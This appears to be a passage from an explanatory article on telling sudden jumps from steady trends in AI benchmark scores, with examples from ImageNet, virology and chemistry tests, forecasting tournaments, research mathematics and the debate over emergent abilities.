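# Jumps or gradual trends: how to tell from benchmark data how AI reaches expert level

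## What counts as a jump in AI progress

A jump in AI progress is a rise in measured ability well beyond what earlier scores would have led an observer to expect. People tend to use the word more loosely, for any change from worse than human specialists to better than them, which AI systems have made in several specialised fields, sometimes within months. This loose usage leads to disputes. When Anthropic announced a leap in hacking skill with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) addressed that dispute. Later that year OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and reported a score of 100% on a test where its previous best cyber model had reached 78.5%. Whether that 21.5-point gain is large depends on how fast scores on the test were rising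 beforehand and how much time passed between the two releases.

### Benchmarks, frontier models and expert baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A typical example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions published in 2020, whose history the newsletter Understanding AI has traced. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much above the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-3, the best language model when the test came out, scored 43.9%, and by 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. Scores then rose slowly, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the result. The test had reached saturation, meaning that scores were so near the maximum that it no longer separated models. The small gains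 after 2023 reflect this ceiling and are not evidence that the models had stopped improving.

A frontier model is one that was among the best on a given measure when its developer released it. A model can be at the frontier in mathematics and well behind it in biology.

An expert baseline is the score that human specialists reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. Those conditions can change the score considerably. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in experimental research, recruited 24 people with experience directly related to the tasks. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI model to write the code, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If the average attempt had been used instead, the baseline would have been lower and easier for AI to reach.

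"Expert" can mean many things, and people who lack time, tools or motivation will produce an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look stronger than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualified them, how the testers recruited them, how long they had, what tools they could use and what incentives they had. Human performance is still useful as a reference because it stays fixed, while the best model's score changes every few weeks.

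The basic plot shows each model as a dot, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical axis. A common choice is to keep only the models that scored strictly higher than every earlier model, so that the dots trace the record. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) labels this "SOTA on release" (state of the art on release). It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities and is the source of much of the data in this field. An expert baseline is a horizontal line across the plot, and the expert crossing is the point where the record rises above that line. The trend is a line fitted to the earlier dots. Extending it to the right gives a predicted score for any later date.

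### Four patterns that go by one name

Suppose the best score on an invented test is 100 in month 0 and rises by 1 point a month, with a new frontier model every three months. The table shows the best score so far in four scenarios that differ only after month 9.

| Month | Steady progress | One model far above the trend | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
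| 9 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| 12 | 112 | 118 | 118 | 115 |
| 15 | 115 | 118 | 121 | 121 |
| 18 | 118 | 118 | 124 | 127 |
| 21 | 121 | 121 | 127 | 133 |

One kind of jump is a single model that scores far above the trend. For example, a release in month 12 might score 118 where the trend predicted 112. If its successors do no better than the old trend, the record stands for half a year until ordinary progress catches up. GPT-4 roughly fit this pattern on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the units are arbitrary (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the technology news site The Decoder called it a genuine outlier at launch.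 Claude 3 Opus then took the lead by 0.3 points.

A level shift is a one-off jump after which progress continues at the old pace. In the table, the record runs parallel to the old trend from month 12 onward, 6 points higher. In month 12 itself, nobody can distinguish the level shift from a lone outlier, because both columns show 118.

A slope change is a lasting change in the pace of progress, in this example from 1 point a month to 2. It starts with a score of 115, only half as far above the trend as the level shift. Three months later the two scores are equal, and by month 21 the slope change is 6 points ahead. Both kinds of change can happen at once, and one of the candidate curves that Epoch AI fitted to its data allows for this.

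The remaining case is steady progress that crosses a human level quickly. It can make the most striking headline, even though nothing unusual happens in the trend at any point.

### A fast crossing without a jump

Suppose the average expert scores 112 on the invented test and the best expert scores 118. AI that improves steadily by 1 point a month matches the average expert in month 12 and the best expert in month 18. It goes from average to best in six months because the two experts are only 6 points apart. The models improve just as fast in the first twelve months, when they score below the average expert and few people outside the field are paying attention.

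The crossing time is how long AI takes to go from a stated lower human level to a stated higher one. Under a steady trend, it equals the width of the human range divided by the pace of progress. If the same experts' scores had spread over 24 points, the same models would have needed two years. A short crossing time can therefore result from rapid progress or from experts who score much alike, so it isn't enough to show that a jump occurred. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that image classifiers took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then 3 years to reach that of a trained one.

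*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a run of benchmarks saturating one after another can be mistaken for a jump, because raw scores don't show how the tests compare in difficulty. If five tests happen to be about equally hard, models that improve at a constant pace will max out all five within a short period.

### Months ahead of trend

To put a size on a suspected jump one needs a unit that works across tests with different scales. Time is the obvious one:

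months ahead of trend = (observed score − predicted score) ÷ monthly rise of the trend

In month 12 of the table, the lone outlier and the level shift are both (118 − 112) ÷ 1 = 6 months ahead of the trend, and the slope change is 3 months ahead. The patterns differ in how this lead changes afterwards. For the outlier, it falls from 6 months to 3 and then to 0. For the level shift, it stays at 6, and for the slope change, it rises from 3 to 6, 9 and then 12. Under steady progress, the lead stays at zero whether or not scores cross the expert level.

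The number of months a model is ahead of the old trend is its gap above the trend divided by the trend's monthly pace, so an error in the estimated pace matters as much as an error in the gap. If the old trend had risen by half a point a month, the same 6-point gap would put the model 12 months ahead. This figure doesn't measure a lead over competitors. Two companies that release equally good models on the same day could both be 12 months ahead of the trend.

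AI Impacts, a research group that studied the history of technology for clues about AI, used a similar formula earlier. To find out how often inventions had broken with past progress, AI Impacts (2019) converted the improvement since the last record into years of progress at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had passed. If a metric stays flat for a hundred years and then makes up all the missing progress at once, the result is zero, so the change does not count as a discontinuity, the group's word for a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* describes the same quantity more simply as how many years early the progress appeared.

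AI Impacts called a discontinuity substantial if it equalled at least ten years of earlier progress, and large if it equalled at least a hundred. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* illustrates the definition with a 2007 record in computer chess, but that advance was worth only a bit over five years of earlier progress, too little to count as substantial. A frontier model six months ahead of its trend falls much further below the threshold. This is a reason to choose the threshold according to the decision that depends on it. Ten years may suit a history of ship sizes, but a hospital or bank that has planned around a date for some AI capability would notice a difference of six months.

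Two cautions from the same work also apply to AI. First, a new point far from the trend line should not be surprising when earlier data are sparse or fit no consistent curve. AI Impacts had a researcher judge in each case whether the record had clearly departed from an established trend. Second, there has to be a trend to compare against. If every earlier model scored 0% on a test, the monthly rise is zero, and the jump cannot be divided by it. AI Impacts treated such beginnings separately, because every measure starts from zero once.

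### Why the pattern matters to people who must prepare

A government that wants safeguards in place before AI reaches 151 on the invented test has until month 51 under steady progress. One outlier in month 12 doesn't change that date, a level shift of 6 points brings it forward to month 45, and a slope change that doubles the pace brings it forward to month 30. But in month 15 the score is 121 after either the level shift or the slope change, so an official who looks only at the latest result cannot know whether 30 months remain or 15. This is why Epoch AI describes the early detection of an acceleration as a warning signal that would give the world more time to respond. Under steady progress, anyone who had drawn the trend in month 0 could have foreseen the crossing a year ahead, but an organisation that waits for AI to match its average specialist before it starts planning has six months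 until AI matches the best one.

### Steps in the record

AI ability may grow smoothly inside a laboratory, but the public sees it only when a company releases a model. A graph of the best score so far therefore rises in steps, and every new record is trivially a small jump. It is more useful to compare the size of each step with the size the trend predicts, which is the trend's pace multiplied by the time since the last record.

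Epoch AI estimates that its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The Decoder reported that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with each leader staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, a new leader would be expected to score about 1.9 points higher than the last one after seven weeks, and 7 points higher after six months. A longer wait between leaders therefore produces a larger jump even if the underlying rate of progress stays the same.

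Actual gains vary widely around such predictions. In Epoch AI's table of record-holders, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points in October 2025, two months after GPT-5 set the record. Six weeks later, Gemini 3 Pro added 2.8 points, well above the 1.6 expected at the predicted pace. But over the whole period since GPT-5, the record rose by 3.1 points, compared with an expected gain of about 4, so Gemini 3 Pro's larger gain made up part of an earlier shortfall. The scores are also uncertain, and the 90% intervals for GPT-5 Pro (148.9 to 152.5) and Gemini 3 Pro (151.3 to 155.1) overlap.

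More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, as Epoch AI warns. In the invented test, if ability rises by 1 point a month and a company releases a model every six months, the best public score is on average 3 points behind the laboratory's. With a release every two months, the average lag is 1 point. Switching to the faster schedule therefore raises the public record by 2 points on average, which a reader of the plot could take for a small level shift even though the pace of research has not changed.

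## Dating the moment AI passed the experts, and how long it took

The best public score rises only when a new model is released, so benchmark data can't show the exact day AI reached an expert baseline. An analyst can only place the crossing between the release dates of the last frontier model that scored below the baseline and the first that scored above it. But the analyst first has to choose whose score to use as the baseline, and that choice can move the date by years, while the two releases are usually months apart.

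### Whose level counts

In ImageNet, an image classification contest that began in 2010, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They could make five guesses for each photograph, and the error rate is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. To find out when programs had passed an untrained person, AI Impacts researchers and a few of their friends did the task themselves, with no time limit. The median error rate among these five people was 19%, which AlexNet beat in 2012 with 15.3%. For a trained person, AI Impacts used the better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories. That annotator's error rate was 5.1%, and a Microsoft program got below it in 2015, so the crossing time from untrained to trained human level was three years.

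*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent research project, dated the same contest differently. It set the beginner error rate at about twice the average human rate of 5.1% and the superhuman rate at half of it, and found that AI reached beginner level in 2013, average level in 2015 and superhuman level in 2017. Microsoft's 2015 program therefore counts as superhuman in one account and average in the other, although both compare it with the same person, who labelled 1,500 images. Hardly anyone practises this task, as AI Impacts pointed out, so nobody knows how well a talented, well-trained person could do.

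Poker has the same problem. In limit Texas hold'em, a variant with fixed bet sizes, the University of Alberta's program Loki played better than the average person in 1997. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates the end of the crossing to 2015, when Alberta's Cepheus became unbeatable, for a total of 18 years. But Polaris, which Alberta had developed in 2007, beat a team of six professionals, so the crossing took about ten years when measured against professionals. An unbeatable program is better than any human by an unknown margin, so its date is only the latest possible date at which AI passed the best player.

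Another choice is whether to compare AI with one specialist or a group. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions about practical problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. For the baseline, virologists answered only questions in their declared areas of expertise and averaged 22.1%.

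That is a low score for people working inside their own speciality. The reason seems to be that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual specialists were worse at finding this consensus than SecureBio had expected. The line therefore represents a virologist working alone. A laboratory group that could discuss the problem would presumably do much better, and the SecureBio author, a virologist, says it is normal to ask several colleagues about a failed experiment. The individual baseline is the right one for an official who worries about what AI adds to a lone attacker, but a research institute that wants to know whether AI can stand in for its collective experience needs a team baseline, which SecureBio did not collect.

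Luck also tends to inflate the best specialist's score. Suppose a virologist who can answer 22% of all questions in the field is tested on 20 of them. Chance alone will produce a score anywhere from 5% to 40% about 97% of the time. If many equally good virologists take such a short test, the top scorer will seem much better than the rest, and AI will seem to need longer to get from the average specialist to the best one. Luck affects the average much less. A baseline made from the best of a few attempts, like TasteVal's, has the same upward bias.

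Finally, the expert line depends on the time and tools allowed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that models can write a detailed laboratory protocol in seconds, while a human expert takes several hours. If both sides had ten minutes, AI would have passed the experts about as soon as it could write a usable protocol, but the crossing would come later if the experts had a week and a library. Either limit is reasonable, but a crossing date is hard to interpret if the limit isn't given.

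### Bracketing the crossing

Once the lines are fixed, the crossing time has an upper and a lower bound. Suppose AI passed the lower human level between dates A1 and A2, and the higher one between B1 and B2. Then:

shortest possible crossing time = B1 − A2
longest possible crossing time = B2 − A1

The winner of the 2011 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 26%, still worse than AI Impacts' untrained volunteers, and AlexNet passed them in 2012. GoogLeNet fell just short of the trained annotator in 2014, with an error rate of 6.7%, and Microsoft passed the annotator in February 2015 with 4.94%. The crossing from the volunteers' level to the annotator's therefore took between two and four years. An uncertainty of a year either way matters little for a crossing that lasted decades, but a great deal for the short crossings of recent years. If the start and end dates are each known only to within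 a three-month window, and the midpoints of those windows are six months apart, the crossing could have taken anywhere from three to nine months.

The date AI passed the experts should be the release date of the first model to beat them, not the date that model was tested. SecureBio ran the VCT on both old and new models and found that the first to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. When SecureBio published this result, AI had been ahead for about a year without anyone knowing. If AI passed the experts before a benchmark existed, testing old models on it is the only way to find out when, and this works only while companies keep those models available.

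A single comparison of humans and AI shows the gap between them on one date, but not how fast that gap is changing. In 2011 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy sorted small images into ten categories by hand and got 94% right, against about 80% for the best program of the time. Researchers would have to test a later program on the same images to measure the pace of progress, and more people to measure the range of human performance. Many announcements that AI has beaten doctors, lawyers or engineers rest on one such comparison, so they can't show whether there was a jump.

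### Dividing the human range by the pace

According to SecureBio's figures, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the VCT, which placed it in the 75th percentile of virologists. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of virologists on the questions they had answered. The score rose 10.2 points in about six months, or roughly 1.7 points a month.

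The average virologist scored 22.1%, which is 11.5 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 1.7 points a month, AI would have needed 11.5 ÷ 1.7 = 6.8 months to gain those points, so it should have passed the average virologist around April 2024. The model that passed the median virologist came out in February 2024. A steady pace therefore predicts the crossing to within about two months, so no jump is needed to explain it. AI took 14 months to go from the median virologist to the 94th percentile.

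The pace comes from only two scores, and only one of the two models, o3, is a reasoning model, meaning that its developers trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. Companies first released such models in September 2024. If they sped up progress on the VCT, the pace before then must have been slower. At 1 point a month, the projected crossing would fall in November 2023, three months before the actual one instead of two months after it. As SecureBio points out, reasoning models cannot have caused the crossing, because it happened before they existed.

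Progress on the test seems to have slowed afterwards. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks such scores, lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, only 4 points above o3's score seven months earlier. The tracker covers few models and may have missed a better one. Errors in the answer key may also be starting to limit scores. SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the experts' key. If the models are right on some of these, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

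### Games and images

Some earlier crossings took much longer. AI Impacts estimates that AI took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play in draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to a high professional level in the video game StarCraft. Poker took 10 to 18 years and ImageNet took three, so there is no typical crossing time.

The 14 months for virology and the 30 years for draughts don't show that progress has become twenty-five times faster, because they cover very different ranges of human skill. The draughts figure runs from a beginner to beyond the world champion, while the virology figure starts with the median specialist and stops short of the best one. A fair comparison would require knowing when AI first matched a layperson at troubleshooting virology experiments, but SecureBio's baseline includes only virologists. Poker also lacked data for the lower end of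 the range, because researchers nearly always tested their programs against professionals or other programs.

ImageNet is also a case where a crossing came with a visible break. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 26% in 2011, and the same pace of 2.2 points a year would have led to 23.8% in 2012. AlexNet reached 15.3% that year, which was 8.5 points better than predicted, or almost four years ahead of trend, and it passed the untrained volunteers in that one step. The estimate of four years is weak, though, because the trend comes from only two contests. If the 2011 winner had done slightly better and reached 24%, the earlier pace would have been 4.2 points a year and AlexNet's lead only about 13 months.

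### Biology and chemistry

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models released between 2022 and October 2025 on two private sets of questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. Each set has more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. The human baseline is 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, scored by people with a PhD in a relevant subject or equivalent professional experience.

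In 2022 the models answered about 23% of the questions correctly, about 40% fewer than the biologists. A model first passed the biologists at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best one answered about 61% correctly, 60% more than the biologists. The best score rose by about 15 points before the crossing and 23 points after it. The endpoints are dated only by year, so the first rise took between 12 and 24 months and the second between 12 and 22. That gives a pace of 0.6 to 1.3 points a month before the crossing and 1.0 to 1.9 after it. Because these ranges overlap, the figures fit a constant pace of slightly over 1 point a month, but they also fit a pace that doubled.

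For laboratory troubleshooting, the Institute's tests give later dates than the VCT does. On the Institute's written questions, where the experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry, a model first beat them in mid-2024. On questions that included images, no model did so until mid-2025. Serious studies therefore support February 2024, mid-2024 and mid-2025 as the date when AI overtook experts at troubleshooting experiments.

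Images can't be the whole explanation, since two-thirds of the VCT questions also have them. The level of the human baseline probably matters more. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the Institute's three sets of image questions, about two to three times what the virologists scored on the VCT. The Institute built its questions around problems a novice has when following a protocol, such as identifying colonies in a petri dish, and a PhD biologist has dealt with those many times. SecureBio's question writers based the VCT on difficulties from their own research and threw out whatever a non-expert could look up. Specialists lose more of their advantage on questions like these because few of them have met any particular problem before, while a model has read something about nearly all of the problems.

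The Institute's dates could also be wrong because AI judges grade the answers to its written troubleshooting questions. The Institute says that checking the quality of such judges is a significant focus of its work. If the judges were biased towards the way AI models write, AI would appear to have passed the experts earlier than it did. This error matters most near the crossing, when the scores are close. By late 2025 the best systems scored roughly 83% on written troubleshooting, almost 90% higher than the biologists' score, and no plausible grading bias would be large enough to reverse that result.

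### Forecasting

Forecasting questions have an advantage over most tests, because nobody knows the answers when the contest begins. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has repeatedly compared AI systems ("bots") with professional forecasters on questions about elections, companies, wars and other events. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

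| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. Because the variation between questions is so large, the summer result is statistically indistinguishable from a draw (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove the teams are equally good, and the bots have not yet won a season.

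The bots' scores showed no progress for four seasons and then closed nearly the whole gap at the next comparison, which looks like a jump. A straight line from the first score to that of spring 2026 would pass through about −6 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −28.6 to −11.4 for that season, so the bots did clearly worse than the line, which counts against perfectly steady progress. But Metaculus also warns that the earlier intervals were wide enough for the true score to have been −15 in all four seasons, and it did not compare bots with professionals again until January 2026. We cannot tell from these scores whether the bots improved in one step during those months or a little with each new model. We also cannot calculate how many months ahead of trend they were, because the earlier trend was flat or falling.

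Other data from the same tournament suggest that better models account for only part of the change. Metaculus runs its own bots, which all use the same simple instructions and differ only in the model. On the spring 2026 questions, the best of them used GPT-5.1 and scored 11.3 against the other Metaculus bots. The bot using o3, which was already available in the second quarter of 2025, scored 8.5, and the confidence intervals overlap. The comparison is rough because these scores are not quite the same as scores against professionals, but the difference of about 3 points is small compared with the 19 points by which the bot team had closed the gap.

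Outside bot-makers had overtaken Metaculus by spring 2026. Metaculus's bot with o3 finished second in the second quarter of 2025, but none of its bots made the top ten in spring 2026. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research processes in parallel, searched the news and combined a number of runs. Elicitation, meaning the tools, instructions and computing budget that bring out a model's best performance, seems to have improved a lot here. The competition also grew, with 54 bot-makers in the second quarter of 2025, 173 bots in spring 2026 and 274 bots in the summer. The ten best bots in a larger field will usually be stronger even if the average bot is no better.

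How the organisers choose the AI team matters nearly as much as how they choose the human one. When Wilson combined all 274 bots of the summer season, the professionals' lead rose from 0.26 points to 12.08. AI also remains below the best individual professional. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and in the summer four did. That is rapid progress over a few months, though Metaculus cautions that luck affects individual rankings more than team comparisons.

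ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with the general public and with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, models had passed the median member of the public by October 2025 but still trailed the superforecasters, with the best model scoring 0.101 against their 0.081. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. If so, AI caught up with the superforecasters sometime in the nine months between those dates. It is unclear how long AI took to get from the public's level to the superforecasters', because models may have passed the public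 well before October 2025.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) questions what this parity means. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus had corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters and an AI system called Cassi came closest, but a program that copied the price would have done at least as well as either on those questions. When humans and AI both score just below the same ceiling, their scores will be nearly equal even if one side is better at forecasting, which makes the date of the crossing much less meaningful.

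Observers who looked at different measures in mid-2026 came to different conclusions about how close AI was to expert forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a Metaculus chart on which AI was approaching the site's community forecast in May but was still far from the professionals. The chart's leading AI, Gemini 3.1, was a single model, whereas the bot team that nearly drew with the professionals that spring combined ten purpose-built systems. Similarly, a standard Metaculus bot came 33rd in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, while a system from the company Preseen came third. By August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not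 compete with the best humans.

### Research mathematics

Open problems in mathematics lack the usual expert baseline, since every expert who has tried them has failed. The nearest equivalent is how fast mathematicians collectively used to solve them. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. The record for a full year had been four, so the recent pace is 16 times the best earlier one. The 32 solutions also exceed the total for 1992 to 2025, so by AI Impacts' measure they represent over 34 years of earlier progress, well above the group's ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

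*Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) quotes the same analysis as finding that AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of the top 300 problems in 2026, while people alone resolved seven. The seven are a poor measure of what mathematicians could do without AI, because many of them now use it. The annual record from earlier years is a better baseline.

No other field here shows such a large break, but the count of solved problems is a poor guide to when it began. Models can improve for years without solving a single problem if the problems remain slightly too hard, and no score shows how close the earlier models came. The milestone djbinder offers from before the wave is the gold-medal result of AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, which put them level with the world's best school students. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the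 most famous problem on the list, followed less than a year and a half later, in November 2026. Olympiad problems have known solutions and are meant to take hours, so the two results aren't on the same scale and can't show how fast AI improved.

Publication dates also make it harder to tell when AI passed the experts. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on one Tuesday in October 2026. A plot of solutions over time would show a jump that day, although the work must have taken longer. They also report how many problems OpenAI tried, which counts of solved problems usually omit. It tried about 4,000, so its model made progress on 9% of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all those tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. A model does not get five times worse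 within months, so the problems must have differed in difficulty, and neither rate can be compared with a later model's unless that model is given the same problems.

Lists that mathematicians drew up before AI could solve anything on them would avoid part of this trouble. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) proposes several, including Hilbert's problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems, though it calls counting solved problems a crude metric and says acceleration in mathematics is likely but hard to benchmark. Even on a fixed list, the date a problem is marked solved may not be the date it was solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. Some had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because someone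 rediscovered or checked the old proof.

### The crossings side by side

In the table, "months between" is the width of the bracket around a single crossing, not the time AI took to go from one human level to another.

| Field | Baseline | Last model below | First model above | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | Median of five untrained people, 19% error | 2011 contest winner, 26% | AlexNet, 2012, 15.3% | About 12 |
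| Images (ImageNet) | Better of two trained annotators, 5.1% error | GoogLeNet, 2014, 6.7% | Microsoft, February 2015, 4.94% | At most 13 |
| Virology (VCT) | Median virologist, own speciality | Not named by SecureBio | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unknown |
| Virology (VCT) | 90th percentile of virologists | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | o3, April 2025 | About 1 |
| Biology questions (UK AI Security Institute) | PhD biologists, 38% | Unnamed | Unnamed, early 2024 | Unknown |
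| Troubleshooting in writing (UK AI Security Institute) | PhD-level experts, 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry | Unnamed | Unnamed, mid-2024 | Unknown |
| Troubleshooting with images (UK AI Security Institute) | PhD-level experts, 42% to 64% | Unnamed | Unnamed, mid-2025 | Unknown |
| Forecasting (ForecastBench) | Superforecasters | Best model of October 2025 | Probable parity, July 2026 | About 9 |
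| Forecasting (Metaculus) | Team of ten professionals | Bot team of summer 2026, by 0.26 points | None yet | Still open |
| Mathematics (djbinder) | Best earlier year, 4 of the top 100 problems | Systems of 2025 | Systems of 2026 | At most 12 |

In virology, the evidence for steady progress depends on a handful of scores, all from models released after AI had passed the median specialist. ImageNet has yearly results, but too few from before AlexNet to establish the earlier trend. The UK AI Security Institute's dates are too coarse to separate a jump from a trend, since a date such as "mid-2024" can cover several months of progress and outsiders cannot match the unnamed models to their releases. The Metaculus series has no comparison with professionals for the months when the gap closed. In mathematics, the change of pace is too large to dismiss, but because the count was near zero beforehand,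 we can't tell whether ability jumped or had been rising towards the level these problems require all along.

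## Choosing a scale: why one measure jumps and another does not

The sudden rise in solved mathematical problems is compatible with steady growth in ability, because the number of solutions and ability are measured on different scales. Whether there is a jump depends on the scale, which is a rule for turning what a model does into a number. The same answers from the same models can show steady growth under one rule and a sudden jump under another.

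### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, it completes the task with probability p^10. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can take before its chance of having made no mistakes falls to s. That number is ln(s) ÷ ln(p). The last column of the table uses s = 50%.

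| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing ten steps | Steps completed with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 |

The gains in per-step accuracy shrink from 10 points to 4 down the table, so progress seems to slow. The chance of completing the task rises by roughly 25 to 30 points from each row to the next, which looks steady. The number of steps doubles twice and then grows fivefold.

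The choice of measure can also make a model look ahead of trend. Suppose accuracy per step rises by 5 points every three months, from 80% to 95%, so that every model is on trend by that measure. Success on the ten-step task then goes from 11% to 20%, 35% and 60%. An analyst who drew a line through the first two of these results would predict about 38% for the fourth model and conclude that it was seven months ahead of trend.

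Sinha and colleagues focused mainly on the opposite illusion. If the length of task a model can complete doubles at regular intervals, its accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Anyone who tests only short tasks will see each gain shrink, from 21 percentage points to 2, and may think progress is stalling.

The formula is only a rough guide because real models' accuracy per step isn't constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. This requires no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on reasoning models. GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in a single answer, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432. The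 formula implies that either length requires more than 99% accuracy per step, so the two models would score less than a percentage point apart on a test of single steps.

### The S-curve between ability and score

Even without a chain of steps, a benchmark score does not rise evenly with ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links the two with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

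C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the steepness of the curve. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. α is large when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can soon do nearly all of them. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a small α.

The score is 20% when α(C − D) is −1.39 and 80% when it is +1.39, so the climb from 20% to 80% takes 2.77 ÷ α units of ability. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year. On a benchmark with α = 10, the climb takes 0.277 units, or about six months of steady progress. With α = 2, it takes two and a half years.

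The score also rises at different rates along the curve. With α = 10, it rises by about 2 points a month when it is near 5%, 11 points a month near 50%, and 2 points a month again near 95%. On a plot, this looks like slow progress, then a breakthrough, then a plateau, even though ability rises at a constant rate.

This affects expert crossings too. Suppose the typical expert scores 40% and the best expert 60%. AI would take less than two months to go from 40% to 60% if α is 10, and almost nine months if α is 2. The crossing time therefore depends on how widely the test's designers spread task difficulty, and α is usually unknown for a single benchmark.

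### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued at length about scales before most of today's benchmarks existed, though that argument concerned the size of models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extending the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. They plotted test scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then scores rose sharply. For LaMDA, a Google model, the rise came at about 10^23. On MMLU, models with up to roughly 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored about as well as guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion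 did far better. The worry was that a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill that smaller models had shown no sign of.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave an explanation similar to the ten-step example in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* A language model writes an answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or a word, and many tests give credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, the score for an answer of L tokens is about p^L. That score stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply, even if p improves smoothly.

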